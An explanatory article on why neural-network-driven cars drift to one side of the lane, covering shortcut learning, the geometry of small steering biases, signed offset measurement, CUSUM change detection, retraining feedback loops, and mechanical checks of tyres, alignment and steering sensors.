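# Steering drift in self-driving cars: how engineers find out why a learned system pulls to one side

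## What steering drift is and how a learned system steers a car

Steering drift is a car's systematic tendency to steer to one side of its intended path. All cars wobble a little to both sides of their path, but drift remains after the wobble averages out. A convenient measure of drift is the signed lateral offset, which is the car's distance in metres from its intended path, positive to the left and negative to the right. When a trained neural network steers the car, drift can appear even though nobody programmed it and no part is visibly broken. Engineers then have to look for the cause in a system that learned its behaviour from recorded driving, so there is no written rule for them to check.

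### The story of the coloured sky

Sheldon Fernandez, chief executive of the deep-learning start-up DarwinAI, described a fault of this kind in BigDATAwire's *Bright Skies, Black Boxes, and AI* (2018). A DarwinAI client developing autonomous vehicles found that its cars would suddenly turn left when the sky was a certain colour. After "months of painful debugging", Fernandez said, the client worked out that the training for this scenario had taken place in the Nevada desert under a sky of a particular tint. The network had learned to associate that tint with turning.

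The story may be true, but it is second-hand, and nobody outside the two companies can check it. Fernandez did not name the client, and his account includes no logs, images or counts of the turns. He also had a commercial interest, since DarwinAI expected to launch its software that autumn, and he used the episode to argue for a more systematic way of finding such behaviour than driving until it appears. By December 2019, according to AIwire's *DarwinAI Team Publishes Key Explainability Paper* (2019), the company was working on a new version of its explainability platform, software meant to show how a network reaches its decisions.

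Fernandez told the story again on the Practical AI podcast, in the episode *Explaining AI explainability*, which Changelog's *Sheldon Fernandez* page dates to 8 June 2020. In this version the sky was a shade of purple, and the car turned left "with increasing statistical frequency" when that shade appeared. That phrase is the only hint in either version that the tendency grew, and it is ambiguous. It may mean that left turns became more common over weeks or months, or only that they were more common under a purple sky than under a blue one. The second reading seems likelier, since a correlation with sky colour would produce that pattern and Fernandez gave no dates or rates. In 2018 he also said that the client found the cause, whereas in 2020 he said that DarwinAI had helped to find it. Both versions come from Fernandez, so the later one does not corroborate the earlier.

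Anecdotes like this have often proved unreliable. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, Gwern collected several decades of versions of a story in which an army trains a network to spot tanks in photographs, but the network learns to recognize the weather instead. In some versions the tanks were photographed under cloud, in others in sun, and in one the two rolls of film were developed to different brightness. Gwern found no primary source and judged the story an urban legend. Real experiments also change in the retelling. In one popular story, a network told wolves from dogs by the snow in the picture. Gwern traces it to researchers who built the bad classifier on purpose to see whether people would notice.

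The sky-colour story is more credible than the tank story because it comes from a named person who claims to have dealt directly with the company. It still isn't evidence of how often such faults occur or how engineers find them, and it describes sudden turns rather than a steady pull. But its mechanism is plausible because of how a learned system steers.

### From the cameras to the road wheels

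A learned system steers a car by repeating the same steps many times a second. Cameras record the scene, and some cars also use radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). A trained neural network, called the driving model, turns the sensor data into either a steering command or a planned path for the next few seconds. If it produces a path, a controller calculates the steering angle needed to follow it. A motor then turns the road wheels, the car moves, and the cameras record a slightly different scene.

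A constant error anywhere in the chain from camera to steering can make the car drift to one side. For example, a camera may point a fraction of a degree away from the direction the software assumes, or the model may plan paths that bend slightly left on straight roads. A passenger can't tell which of these errors is causing the drift.

Designs differ in how much of the chain a single network covers. In a modular design, separate stages pass each other results that engineers can read. Autonomous Vehicle International describes how such a stack changes lanes. Perception software detects the car's surroundings, and localization software determines its position. Planning software checks that the manoeuvre is safe and computes a speed profile and a sideways path from the centre of one lane to the centre of the next. Control software then issues the steering commands. An engineer who suspects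 drift in a car like this can compare the lane centre from perception with the path from planning and see in which stage the two diverge.

An end-to-end model is a driving model that developers train as one network, from sensor data to path or steering, without hand-written stages in between. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) describe a gradual shift in the field towards such models, which they attribute to advances in deep learning, large training datasets and better sensors. They also note that the decisions these models make in real time lack interpretability. An engineer investigating drift may find no quantity called "lane centre" to check between the pixels and the path, only millions or billions of unlabelled numbers.

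ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network), built in 1988, was the first vehicle driven by a neural network, which took camera images and laser range readings as input. Nvidia's PilotNet of 2016 used a much larger convolutional network, a type suited to images, and learned to steer by observing human drivers. Nvidia said the training data came from only 20 example runs, Fleet Management Weekly reported.

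Current models are far larger and plan further ahead. Nvidia gives figures for one of them, Alpamayo 1.5. The model takes in video, navigation inputs and the car's recent motion, and outputs a path of 64 points, one for each tenth of a second over the next 6.4 seconds. At 50 km/h, that path is about 89 metres long. The model has roughly ten billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training. Most of them are in a general-purpose part that handles images and language, and 2.3 billion are in the part that produces the path.

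The best recent first-hand account of how a developer puts such a planner into a car comes from Motional, an autonomous-vehicle company. In September 2026, it described tests on a real car with a deep-learning planner and a separate safety system as backup. Both Motional and MIT AeroAstro's article on the same work, *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, describe a learned planner as taking in camera and lidar data and producing a trajectory. Motional tested an earlier experimental version of its planner, with what it calls "notable gaps", so the tests show how one company builds these systems but not what paying passengers now ride in.

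### Imitation, and what else a network can pick up

Most of these models learn by imitation learning, in which developers train them to reproduce what an expert driver, human or programmed, did in recorded situations. Each recorded moment comes with a training label, which is the answer the model should give, such as the path the car then took. During training, an algorithm compares the model's output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the difference, and repeats this over a very large number of moments. The planner in Motional's tests used a variant called inverse reinforcement learning. It learned a scoring rule that rates the human driver's choices highly, and it plans by that rule.

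Two consequences matter for steering drift. The first is that the model reproduces its labels, including their mistakes. If the labels place the path ten centimetres to one side of the correct one, a model that has learned perfectly will drive ten centimetres to that side. comma.ai, a company that makes driver-assistance software, traced a rightward drift in its own driving model to a fault of this kind.

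The other consequence is that training rewards the use of anything that helps predict the label, even if it is unrelated to driving. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not affect that answer and fails to predict it elsewhere. For example, if the drives with left turns were recorded under one colour of sky and the rest under another, sky colour would help predict the bends in those recordings without causing them.

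The usual check on a trained model does not catch this. Developers normally leave some of the recorded drives out of training and measure the model's accuracy on them. If these drives come from the same collection as the training data, they contain the same coincidence, and a model that relies on it scores well. The World Economic Forum's *When AI tries to make sense of nonsense* (2021) makes this point about image classifiers that reach confident decisions from scraps of a picture that mean nothing to a person. Those scraps are valid signals within the dataset, so measuring accuracy cannot reveal that the model relies on them.

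In 1991, Dean Pomerleau, then a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, was training a network to steer a specially equipped Humvee by driving it himself for a few minutes and then letting the network take over. By his account in Scientific American's *Can We Open the Black Box of AI?*, this seemed to go well until the vehicle approached a bridge and swerved to one side, and he had to grab the wheel to avoid a crash. He found the reason only after testing the network's responses to many different visual stimuli. The network had learned a shortcut, judging the road's direction from the grass along its sides, and there was no grass on the bridge.

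Pomerleau was also recalling events from twenty-five years earlier. But he was the engineer who held the wheel and diagnosed the problem, and he names the cue, the place where it failed and the kind of test that revealed it.

His network failed abruptly because the main cue it steered by disappeared. A weaker shortcut could have a less obvious effect. Many small influences combine to produce a network's steering output, so a minor cue might push the steering slightly to the left whenever it is present, too slightly for anyone to call it a turn. Whether that push matters depends on how the car responds to it over the following metres.

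### How a tenth of a degree becomes a drift

At ordinary speeds and small steering angles a simple geometric model describes a car well enough. It treats the car as if it had one wheel in front and one behind, at a distance L from each other, the wheelbase. When the front wheel stands at an angle δ to the body, the car follows a circle, and the curvature κ of that circle (one divided by its radius) is

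κ = tan(δ) / L

A typical family car has a wheelbase of about 2.8 metres. If its steering is biased 0.1 degrees to the left, the curvature of its path is the tangent of 0.1 degrees (0.001745) divided by 2.8, or 0.00062 per metre. The car follows a circle with a radius of about 1,600 metres, and no passenger would notice the bend.

As long as the car has not turned far, it moves sideways by about κs²/2 over a distance s, so doubling the distance quadruples the offset. The offset is 3 centimetres after 10 metres, 0.78 metres after 50 metres (3.6 seconds at 50 km/h), and about 3.1 metres after 100 metres, which is most of the width of a lane.

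That is the result if nothing corrects the error. A working driving model does correct it, since a car left of centre produces camera images that call for steering to the right. Suppose that for each metre of offset the model adds 0.005 per metre of curvature back towards the path, and call this number k. The car then comes to rest, sideways, where the correction exactly cancels the bias:

offset = bias curvature / k = 0.00062 / 0.005 ≈ 0.12 metres

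The car drives on, parallel to its intended path and about 12 centimetres to the left of it, for as long as bias and correction stay as they are. (A correction for offset alone would in fact make the car weave, between zero and 25 centimetres from the path, with about 89 metres from one swing to the next. A real system also corrects the direction in which the car points. That second correction damps the weaving and disappears once the car runs parallel to the path, so it leaves the resting offset unchanged.)

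The resting offset is the bias divided by the strength of the correction. Doubling the bias to 0.2 degrees moves the offset to 25 centimetres, and halving the strength of the correction at the original bias has the same effect. A drift that gets worse can therefore come from a larger bias or from a model that steers back more weakly.

Faulty labels of the kind described earlier act differently. They shift the path that the model treats as correct, by some distance y₀, and the model then corrects towards the wrong line. The two errors add:

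offset = y₀ + bias curvature / k

Increasing k, the strength of the correction, shrinks the second term but does not change the first, y₀. If y₀ is 20 centimetres and the bias is the same as before, the car settles 32 centimetres to the left. Making k ten times as large only reduces this to 21 centimetres.

### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

Engineers test driving models in two ways, and a steering bias looks different in each. In an open-loop test, they run the model on recorded data, so its output does not affect the next image. If the model steers left, the next image still comes from a car that a human kept in the lane. In a closed-loop test, the model steers the car, on a road or in a simulator, so its output does affect the next image.

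In an open-loop test, the 0.1-degree bias is easy to miss because it stays at 0.1 degrees on every frame and doesn't build up into an offset. Suppose the model's steering differs from the human's by random amounts with a standard deviation of one degree. The average size of the error, regardless of direction, is 0.798 degrees without the bias and 0.802 degrees with it, a difference that could be mistaken for noise. The signed average, in which left and right errors cancel, shows the full 0.1 degrees, but a team can't calculate it if it records only the size of each error and not the direction.

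Open-loop tests also show little about how strongly the model corrects its position. Human drivers spend most of their time near the middle of the lane, so recordings contain few moments in which the car is half a metre off centre and steers back. This also gives the model few recoveries to imitate in training, so it can steer poorly off centre even when it scores well on the recordings.

A closed-loop test includes both the bias and the correction, so it measures the offset that a passenger would experience. It can also miss a fault. With k at 0.03 per metre, the same 0.1-degree bias leaves the car only 2 centimetres off centre, which most people wouldn't investigate. If the correction weakens, for instance on a road with worn lane markings, the bias moves the car to the side again.

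## Measuring the drift and reading its pattern over time

Engineers need to know the size and direction of a steering drift before they can look for its cause. The usual scores for a driving model don't help much because they average the squared or absolute steering error, which discards its direction. Scores for planned paths have the same problem. Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) note in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* that the common L2 error, the distance between planned and recorded positions, can be the same for a merge into the left lane and a merge into the right, even when another car occupies one of them.

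In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) tested how well such scores predict driving. They trained 45 models in the CARLA driving simulator and compared each model's error on recorded drives with its success in reaching destinations in a simulated town. Among the better half of the models, the strength of the correlation was only 0.39 for squared error and 0.61 for absolute error, where 1 would be perfect. Two of the models had similar errors on the recordings, yet one crashed in every trial and the other completed most of them. Aich and colleagues later used more towns and measures of driving and found an even weaker relation.

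Codevilla and colleagues also tried a score meant to detect one-sided errors. They reasoned that random errors only make a car weave, whereas a steady bias ends in a crash, so they added up the signed errors over a stretch of driving and took the absolute value of the total. To their surprise, this did not predict success any better. That result is weak evidence against signed measures, because the trials were city journeys and the failing model they examined usually crashed by mistiming a turn or turning the wrong way rather than drifting. The score also averaged the absolute values across stretches, so a stretch with a pull to the left counted the same as one with a pull to the right.

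A signed average can also hide drift that varies in direction. In *Imitation Learning* (2023), comma.ai's founder, who writes as geohot, described the company's first steering model. He wrote that models of this kind can score very well on held-out recordings, but on a highway the car drove for perhaps ten seconds before its errors accumulated and it drifted to one side of the lane or the other. If half of such runs end on the left and half on the right, the average offset can be zero even though the car is unusable. Engineers therefore need the spread of the offsets as well as their mean.

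### Offset, curvature error and takeovers

The most direct measure is the signed lateral offset, which is the car's distance to the left or right of its intended path. Counting left as positive matches the convention in the lane-support test protocol of Euro NCAP (2019), which rates the safety of new cars in Europe. An earlier version of the protocol (Euro NCAP, 2017) also specifies that testers measure the distance from the centre of the car's front. If a car points one degree to the left of its path, the centre of its front bumper lies about 6 centimetres further left than the middle of its rear axle, so two teams that measure from different points can disagree about a drift of that size.

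On a marked road, the lane centre is the obvious choice for the intended path. But if engineers locate it with the same camera that the model steers by, and that camera points slightly to one side, the error shifts both the steering and the measurement, so part of the drift goes unmeasured. They can avoid this by using a second camera aimed at the lane line beside the car, or satellite positioning accurate to a few centimetres.

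The curvature error is the curvature the model outputs minus the curvature of the path it should follow, again positive to the left. Engineers should compute it on recordings of human driving, where its average equals the bias. When the model is steering, the error falls to zero once the car settles at its resting offset, so it no longer shows the bias.

Driver takeovers, in which the driver overrides the system, give a rougher measure. A car that drifts left should have more takeovers that correct to the right. If both directions were equally likely, 40 takeovers would split 28 to 12 or more unevenly only about one time in 60.

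However, most takeovers have nothing to do with drift. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected takeovers from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of them, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. The drivers sometimes stepped in too late, or when the system's plan was fine. Before counting how often drivers steered left or right, engineers have to pick out the takeovers that happened during plain lane keeping. Even those may not split evenly between left and right in a car that doesn't drift, since drivers on a two-way road may be quicker to steer away from oncoming traffic than from the verge.

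Drivers who keep their hands on the wheel can also hide a drift. In *Impact of lane keeping assist system camera misalignment on driver behavior*, Romano, Maggi and colleagues gave 16 people a lane-keeping assistant with a deliberate error in its sideways position. An error of 0.66 metres shifted the car's average position by only 0.1 metres, because the drivers corrected most of it. Offsets measured while a person shares the steering can therefore be several times smaller than the underlying fault. The log should record the driver's force on the steering wheel so that engineers can set aside the stretches where the driver was steering.

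### Comparing like with like

An average offset also depends on which roads the car drove. *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles* (2025) fitted a straight line to measurements from the middle of bends:

offset = 0.214 − 8.327 × κ

where κ is the curvature of the road. The constant is an offset of 0.214 metres to one side that remains when the effect of the bends is taken away, and the other term is a push towards the outside of the bend. With a radius of 50 metres, the formula gives an offset of 0.05 metres for bends one way and 0.38 metres for bends the other way. A team that looked at only one kind of bend would find either almost no drift or a serious one. The average of the two is the constant, so equal numbers of matching left and right bends remove the effect. The line accounts for about two thirds of the variation in the data, so single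 bends can lie well away from it.

The push can also be towards the inside of a bend. A Dutch field test, reported in *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, found that a lane-keeping system placed the car significantly further left in left-hand bends than on straights. Engineers therefore cannot apply one system's correction to another. *OpenLKA* (2025) adds that the offset at a given curvature differs between entering and leaving a bend, so engineers should compare whole bends or only the steady middle part.

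Human drivers don't keep to the lane centre in bends. In *Curve Trajectory Model for Human Preferred Path Planning of Automated Vehicles* (2023), several test drivers cut the corners, and their offset from the lane centre grew almost in proportion to the curvature. A model trained on such drivers should do the same, so its offset in a bend may be faithful imitation. It is therefore fairer to compare the model's offset with that of human drivers in the same bend than to measure it from the lane centre alone.

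Speed matters as well, since sideways acceleration is curvature times the square of speed. A bend with a radius of 200 metres produces about 1 m/s² at 50 km/h and almost 4 m/s² at 100 km/h. *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior* (2024) accounts for speed by plotting human drivers' distance from the centreline against sideways acceleration instead of curvature. The same plot works for a driving model. The slope of the fitted line measures how much the driver or model cuts corners, and the line's value at zero acceleration is the general offset.

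Driving a road in both directions separates the effects of the car from the effects of the place. If a car sits 0.15 metres left of its path northbound and 0.03 metres right southbound, half the sum of the signed offsets, 0.06 metres to the left, is the same in both directions and is attributed to the car. Half the difference, 0.09 metres, changes sides with the direction of travel, as the effect of a crosswind or a slope across the whole road would. But many roads are highest in the middle and fall away to both edges, so in right-hand traffic the surface slopes down to the right in either direction, and its pull is wrongly counted as part of the car's own offset.

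### An example car and the right unit for its statistics

An invented car will carry the arithmetic from here on. Its owner made 120 drives between August and November, 30 in each month, and the average offset of each drive is one measurement. The mean of the 120 measurements is 0.06 metres to the left, and their standard deviation, the typical scatter from drive to drive, is 0.20 metres. The standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the mean, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of drives:

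0.20 / √120 ≈ 0.018 metres

The mean is more than three standard errors from zero, so the invented car very probably does drift left.

The calculation has to count drives, not video frames, because frames from the same drive are not independent. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same scene, and all the frames of a drive share its weather, route and load, so thousands more frames from one evening add almost no information about other evenings. A 20-minute drive at ten frames a second contains 12,000 frames, and all the drives together contain 1.44 million. If engineers treated each frame as an independent measurement with the same scatter, they would get an absurdly small standard error of 0.17 millimetres. With several cars, the right unit may be the car, because drives by one car share its camera mounting and wheel alignment.

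Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, follow this principle in a different setting. They retrained openpilot, comma.ai's open-source driver-assistance software, and compared versions scene by scene in 433 simulated scenes. They estimated the uncertainty of each difference by bootstrap, which means redrawing the set of scenes at random many times and recomputing the result. They also allowed for the training seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run. On a score from 0 to 1, they accepted a difference as real only if it exceeded 0.020 with three seeds per version, or 0.034 with one. If a team trains a new model once and finds that it drifts slightly less, the improvement may come only from the random choices in that training run.

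The invented car's mean offset of 0.06 metres combines an average of 0.21 metres to the left on its 30 drives at dusk with an average of 0.01 metres on the other 90. The standard deviation within each group is about 0.18 metres, so the difference of 0.20 metres has a standard error of about 0.04 metres. Chance does not plausibly explain a difference five times its standard error, provided that the engineers had a reason beforehand to split the drives by light. If they had tried twenty arbitrary splits, they could expect one to look significant at the usual 5% level by chance, and they would need new drives to confirm it.

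Even a reliable difference in drift between dusk and other times doesn't show that the light causes it. The dusk drives may all be commutes home on the same road, in the same direction and in heavy traffic. Engineers can start by comparing them with midday drives on that road in that direction.

The contrast does explain why the drift seemed to grow. As sunset moved into the evening commute, dusk drives went from 10% to 40% of the total:

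| Month | Drives | Dusk drives | Mean offset (m, left) |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | 30 | 3 | 0.03 |
| September | 30 | 6 | 0.05 |
| October | 30 | 9 | 0.07 |
| November | 30 | 12 | 0.09 |

The mean tripled from August to November only because the mix of drives changed. The model stayed the same, and the car drove no worse at dusk in November than in August. The monthly means are also a poor way to detect this change. Each is based on 30 drives and has a standard error of about 0.037 metres, so the rise of 0.06 metres is little more than its own standard error of 0.05 metres.

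### Detecting a change with a cumulative sum

Engineers who monitor the offsets as they arrive need a rule for deciding when the offsets have shifted. Rerunning an ordinary significance test after every new batch of data is a bad rule because each test is another chance for a false alarm. In experiments reported in *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* (2023), this repeated testing raised many false alarms on models whose accuracy was constant, while methods based on the cumulative sum (CUSUM) kept the false alarm rate close to the intended 5%.

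A CUSUM adds up deviations that are too small to notice one at a time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) sets out the standard form. The engineer chooses a target μ₀, which is the mean offset of a healthy car, an allowance a, often half a standard deviation, and a threshold h, commonly four standard deviations. After each drive with offset x, two sums change:

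S⁺ = max(0, previous S⁺ + x − μ₀ − a)

S⁻ = max(0, previous S⁻ − x + μ₀ − a)

S⁺ grows when the car keeps to the left of the target, and S⁻ grows when it keeps to the right. The allowance keeps ordinary scatter from adding up. Neither sum can fall below zero, so a run of good drives can't build up a negative total that would delay a later alarm. The chart raises an alarm when either sum exceeds h.

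For the invented car, the 90 drives outside dusk supply a target of 0.01 metres. With a standard deviation of 0.20 metres, the allowance is 0.10 and the threshold 0.80. Each dusk drive therefore adds its offset minus 0.11 to the upper sum:

| Dusk drive | Offset (m) | Change | S⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.19 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.02 | −0.09 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.26 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.41 | +0.30 | 0.55 |
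| 5 | −0.05 | −0.16 | 0.39 |
| 6 | 0.33 | +0.22 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.15 | +0.04 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.28 | +0.17 | 0.82 |

The sum passes 0.80 on the eighth dusk drive, in September. The last time the sum was zero is an estimate of when the shift began. Here that is before the first drive in the table, so the car had drifted at dusk from the start.

A lower threshold would have raised the alarm sooner but caused more false alarms. With the settings above, a healthy car triggers a false alarm about once in 170 drives if its offsets are independent and follow a bell curve. *Monitoring Machine Learning Models* also found that other tests were more reliable than CUSUM for teams that want an alarm only when a shift exceeds a certain size.

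A single chart for all 120 drives would have responded slowly, because even in November the average drive lies only 0.06 metres above the August mean, which is less than the allowance. This is a reason to keep a separate chart for each condition. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) does this for groups of patients, with few false alarms and short delays in its simulations. But every additional chart can produce false alarms, so it is better to chart a few well-chosen conditions than fifty.

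The method needs nothing from inside the network. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) makes this argument for an image classifier whose parameters are too many and too obscure to monitor directly, and it applies equally to a driving model. ("Concept drift" is the statistical term for a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the right answers, and has nothing to do with steering.)

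Automatic correction requires more caution. *Fault detection in propulsion motors in the presence of concept drift* (2024) describes software that responds to a detected shift by subtracting the recent average error from later readings. This keeps a motor monitor usable, but in a drift investigation it would make 0.21 metres to the left the new zero, and the chart would stop showing the offset while the car still drove off centre. Engineers therefore have to keep the raw offsets in the log.

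### What the pattern over time suggests

Developers normally fix a model's parameters when training ends and change them only with a software release. If drift grows between two releases, the cause is usually a change in the car or in the scenes it encounters.

A sudden change in the drift at a software release suggests that the new software caused it. Companies often send out updates in stages, so engineers should line up the drives by days since each car installed the update rather than by calendar date. An effect of the update then still appears as a sudden change, while a seasonal change is spread out because it falls a different number of days after each car's update. The cause may not be the driving model, because the same update may have changed the controller or the camera calibration.

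A slow rise in drift over months suggests that the car is driving more often in conditions that make it drift, as with the invented car. Engineers can check this by comparing drives made in the same condition. If the offset at dusk is the same in August and November, only the mix of drives has changed, and the drift should shrink again in spring. If the offset at dusk has also grown, there is another cause, such as wear in the steering. Wet roads and streetlights could also produce a seasonal rise. In the Dutch field test, the cars detected lane markings worst at night under streetlights in the rain, a combination that becomes more common towards winter.

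Some drifts start near zero on every drive and grow over the first half hour. Hardware that warms up can cause this, such as a gyroscope (a sensor that measures rotation) whose readings shift with temperature. Engineers can plot the offset against time since the start and compare cold starts with restarts after a short stop. If heat is the cause, a car restarted while still warm should drift almost at once. They need the comparison because many drives begin on city streets and end on a highway, and the change of road could produce the same curve.

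If one car drifts and others with the same software on the same roads do not, the model's parameters can't be the whole explanation, because all the cars share them. A knocked camera or poor wheel alignment is more likely. But drift in many cars doesn't prove that the model is at fault, because a whole production batch can leave the factory with the same misaligned bracket.

The last pattern is a drift that grows with each retrained model, always to the same side. On the road, it looks like a small step at each release, mixed with the effects of seasons and new cars. To isolate it, engineers can run every archived version on the same set of human-driven recordings, so that only the model differs between runs, and compare the average signed curvature error.

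### How retraining can feed a drift

A drift can grow across retrainings because deployed cars produce the recordings used to train the next model. If a car drove 12 centimetres left of its intended path and the path it drove becomes the training label, the next model learns that offset, and any bias that arises again in training adds to it.

Let q be the share of the training data that comes from the model's own drives, and let δ be the offset that each training adds. If human drivers supply the rest and keep to the intended path, then

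next offset = q × current offset + δ

With δ at 12 centimetres and half the data from the model's own drives, successive models settle at 12, 18 and 21 centimetres, approaching 24. With 80% from its own drives, they settle at 12, 22, 29 and 35 centimetres, approaching 60. The limit is δ / (1 − q), where q is the share of data from the model's own drives, so the offset grows indefinitely only if the data includes no human driving. The calculation assumes that each training adds the same δ, but a bias caused by the random training seed would change sides from run to run and partly cancel out.

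Taori and Hashimoto (2022) proved a limit of the same form in *Data Feedback Loops* for models that learn partly from their own output. The total bias cannot exceed the error added by one round of training multiplied by the ratio of all new data to new human data. That ratio is 2 when half of the new data comes from the model and 5 when 80% does. The proof assumes that the error added by training does not grow as the dataset grows, and that the model's behaviour does not affect which inputs it receives. A car violates the second assumption because its steering changes what the camera records next.

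In these experiments, feedback sometimes increased a bias and sometimes barely changed it. A classifier trained on pictures, half of which showed dogs, labelled 80% of its own new data for 90 rounds, and the share of pictures it called dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points. Its accuracy improved because the dataset grew, so a team that watched only accuracy would have seen steady progress. Another model labelled pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first version already labelled 90% as women, and 16 rounds later the figure was 97%. Most of the increase from 70% to 97% therefore came from the first training, and the feedback preserved that bias and added the rest.

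Taori and Hashimoto trace the difference to how a model handles uncertain cases. A model that reproduces the spread of answers in its training data is fairly stable, but one that always gives the most likely answer can turn the majority answer into its only answer. Many driving planners always pick the top option. The one that Ren and colleagues studied, for example, produces 32 candidate paths and drives the one with the highest score. If 60% of the recordings of some ambiguous road passed slightly to the left, such a planner might pass on the left every time. This is an inference from experiments on pictures and text, none of which measured steering.

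Driver corrections can create their own feedback loop. If a car drifts left and drivers correct it, the corrections teach the next model to move right, as intended. But corrections can also be one-sided for other reasons. For example, drivers who nudge the car away from oncoming trucks make many corrections to the right and few to the left, and a model that doesn't connect these corrections with the trucks may learn to keep right everywhere.

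Another problem is that the recorded path includes the system's own mistake in the moments before a correction. Ren and colleagues generated alternative paths, including the human correction shifted up to 2.5 seconds earlier, and replaced the recorded path when a learned scoring model rated an alternative clearly higher. In tests on 587 reconstructed traffic scenes, the original model succeeded in 70.87%, a model that simply imitated the recordings in 75.30%, and one trained on the revised paths in 81.60%. The imitation model did slightly worse than the original when other cars cut in (by five scenes) and when the car had to pass an obstacle (by one), but differences this small may be noise. Ren and colleagues did not report left and right errors separately, so their results don't show whether takeover data makes a model pull to one side.

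A model can learn from its own drives without copying its errors if the labels come from another source. Gao and colleagues let openpilot drive through simulated scenes in five rounds and trained it on the situations it got into. For most of these situations, a program with access to the map supplied the label, a path leading back to where the human driver had been in the lane. The original model left the road or its route in 132 of 433 test scenes. Training on human recordings alone reduced this to 56, and the finished model averaged 16. However, the program takes the path's sideways position from the human driver, so if the recorded drivers kept left, the model would too.

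The loop can also run through a simulator. comma.ai's release notes for *openpilot 0.11* describe a large network that learns to simulate driving from fleet recordings, and a small driving model that then trains inside the simulation. If many of those recordings come from cars steered by an earlier, drifting version, the simulator might learn part of the drift as normal car behaviour. To check for any of these loops, a team needs a record of whether a human or a model steered each training drive and, if a model, which version. It can then compare the average offset in the human-steered and model-steered recordings and calculate the share q.

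## Ruling out the vehicle, the calibration and the surrounding software

A drift can start before the driving model, inside it or after it, and the log from one straight, level road often narrows this down. Engineers compare the curvature the model outputs with the curvature the car drives, which is its turning rate divided by its speed. The car with the 0.1-degree steering bias, for example, settles 12 centimetres left of its path and drives straight ahead there, yet the model keeps outputting a slight curve to the right because the camera images show the car off centre. A lasting gap like this points to the tyres, the steering or the controller. If the car runs 12 centimetres off centre and the model outputs no correction, the steering is following the model's output, and the fault is in the camera, its calibration or the model.

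### Tyres, wheel alignment and the slope of the road

Mechanics were diagnosing cars that pull to one side long before neural networks steered any. Under Nissan's *Diagnosis of Vehicle Pull (Drift) and/or Steering Wheel Off-Center* (2023), a car pulls if all four wheels cross into the next lane in under seven seconds at 60 mph with no correction from the driver. The test road must slope sideways by less than 1.5 degrees.

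The tyres are the first thing to check, since a tyre that is very slightly cone-shaped rolls towards one side. Toyota's *Repair Manual Supplement* (2008) names both this fault, called conicity, and wheel alignment as causes of pulling. After checking pressure and wear, Nissan's mechanics swap the left and right tyres and drive again. If the car now pulls the other way, a tyre is at fault, and they move single tyres between front and rear to find which one. If the car still pulls the same way, they measure the alignment.

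The two alignment angles that matter most are camber and caster. Camber is the sideways lean of a wheel, and a car tends to pull towards the side where the top of the wheel leans further out. Caster is the backward tilt of the axis about which a front wheel steers, and a car tends to pull towards the side with less of it. Chrysler's *Vehicle Pulls Or Leads Right Or Left* (2015) warns that the two effects can cancel, so changing both angles in the wrong combination does not correct the pull. It also distinguishes a pull from an off-centre steering wheel, which drivers often mistake for one. A car can run straight with its steering wheel turned a few degrees off centre.

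A mechanical pull at Nissan's threshold matters little once a driving model corrects it. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has to move 2.7 metres sideways to leave the lane completely. At 60 mph it covers 188 metres in seven seconds, so the curvature of the pull is 2 × 2.7 / 188², or about 0.00015 per metre. With the correction strength assumed earlier, 0.005, the car would settle only 3 centimetres off centre.

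The invented car sits 21 centimetres to the left at dusk. By the same arithmetic, a pull strong enough to cause that would carry the car out of its lane within three seconds of the driver letting go of the wheel. The owner would also notice the pull at noon, when the car's average offset is only one centimetre. Tyres and alignment therefore can't explain the dusk drift.

A sloping road also pulls a car towards its low side. Nissan notes that on freeways with a crown, where the road slopes down from the middle to both edges, a car may drift left in the left lane and right in the right lane, so changing lanes is a quick test for this effect. Chrysler's mechanics drive a road in both directions and average the two times to the lane edge. Like the two-way comparison of offsets, this cancels the effect of wind but not the pull of the crown. Chrysler accepts this because it wants the car to run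 straight on a normal crown, but engineers looking for a fault in the car need a flat road or a measurement of the slope.

The slope sensor needs checking too, and Nissan's method for checking its tilt gauge works for any slope sensor. The mechanic reads the gauge, turns the car around on the same spot and reads it again. If the readings are −1 and +3 degrees, the gauge is off by their average, +1 degree, and the floor slopes by 2 degrees.

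### The zero point of the steering sensor

Most cars have a sensor that reports the steering angle, and its zero may not match the position in which the car runs straight. Nvidia defines the steering offset as the difference between the actual and the measured steering. If the car runs straight while the sensor reads 0.1 degrees right, the offset is 0.1 degrees left. A controller that relies on the sensor then constantly steers 0.1 degrees too far left. In the earlier example, this error put the car 12 centimetres off centre, four times as far as a pull at Nissan's threshold. *Real-Time Calibration of the Steering Wheel Angle Sensor* (Larsén, 2017), a thesis written with the truck maker Scania, notes that such offsets can be temporary as well as permanent, so a single workshop check may miss them.

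Software can estimate the offset while the car drives. Autoware Foundation's *Steer Offset Estimator*, part of an open-source system for automated vehicles, uses the relation between steering and turning. At small angles

turning rate = (v / L) × (measured angle + offset)

where v is the speed and L the wheelbase. At 14 m/s with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, v / L is 5 per second, so one degree of steering turns the car by 5 degrees per second. If the sensor reads zero and the car turns left at 0.5 degrees per second, the offset is 0.1 degrees to the left.

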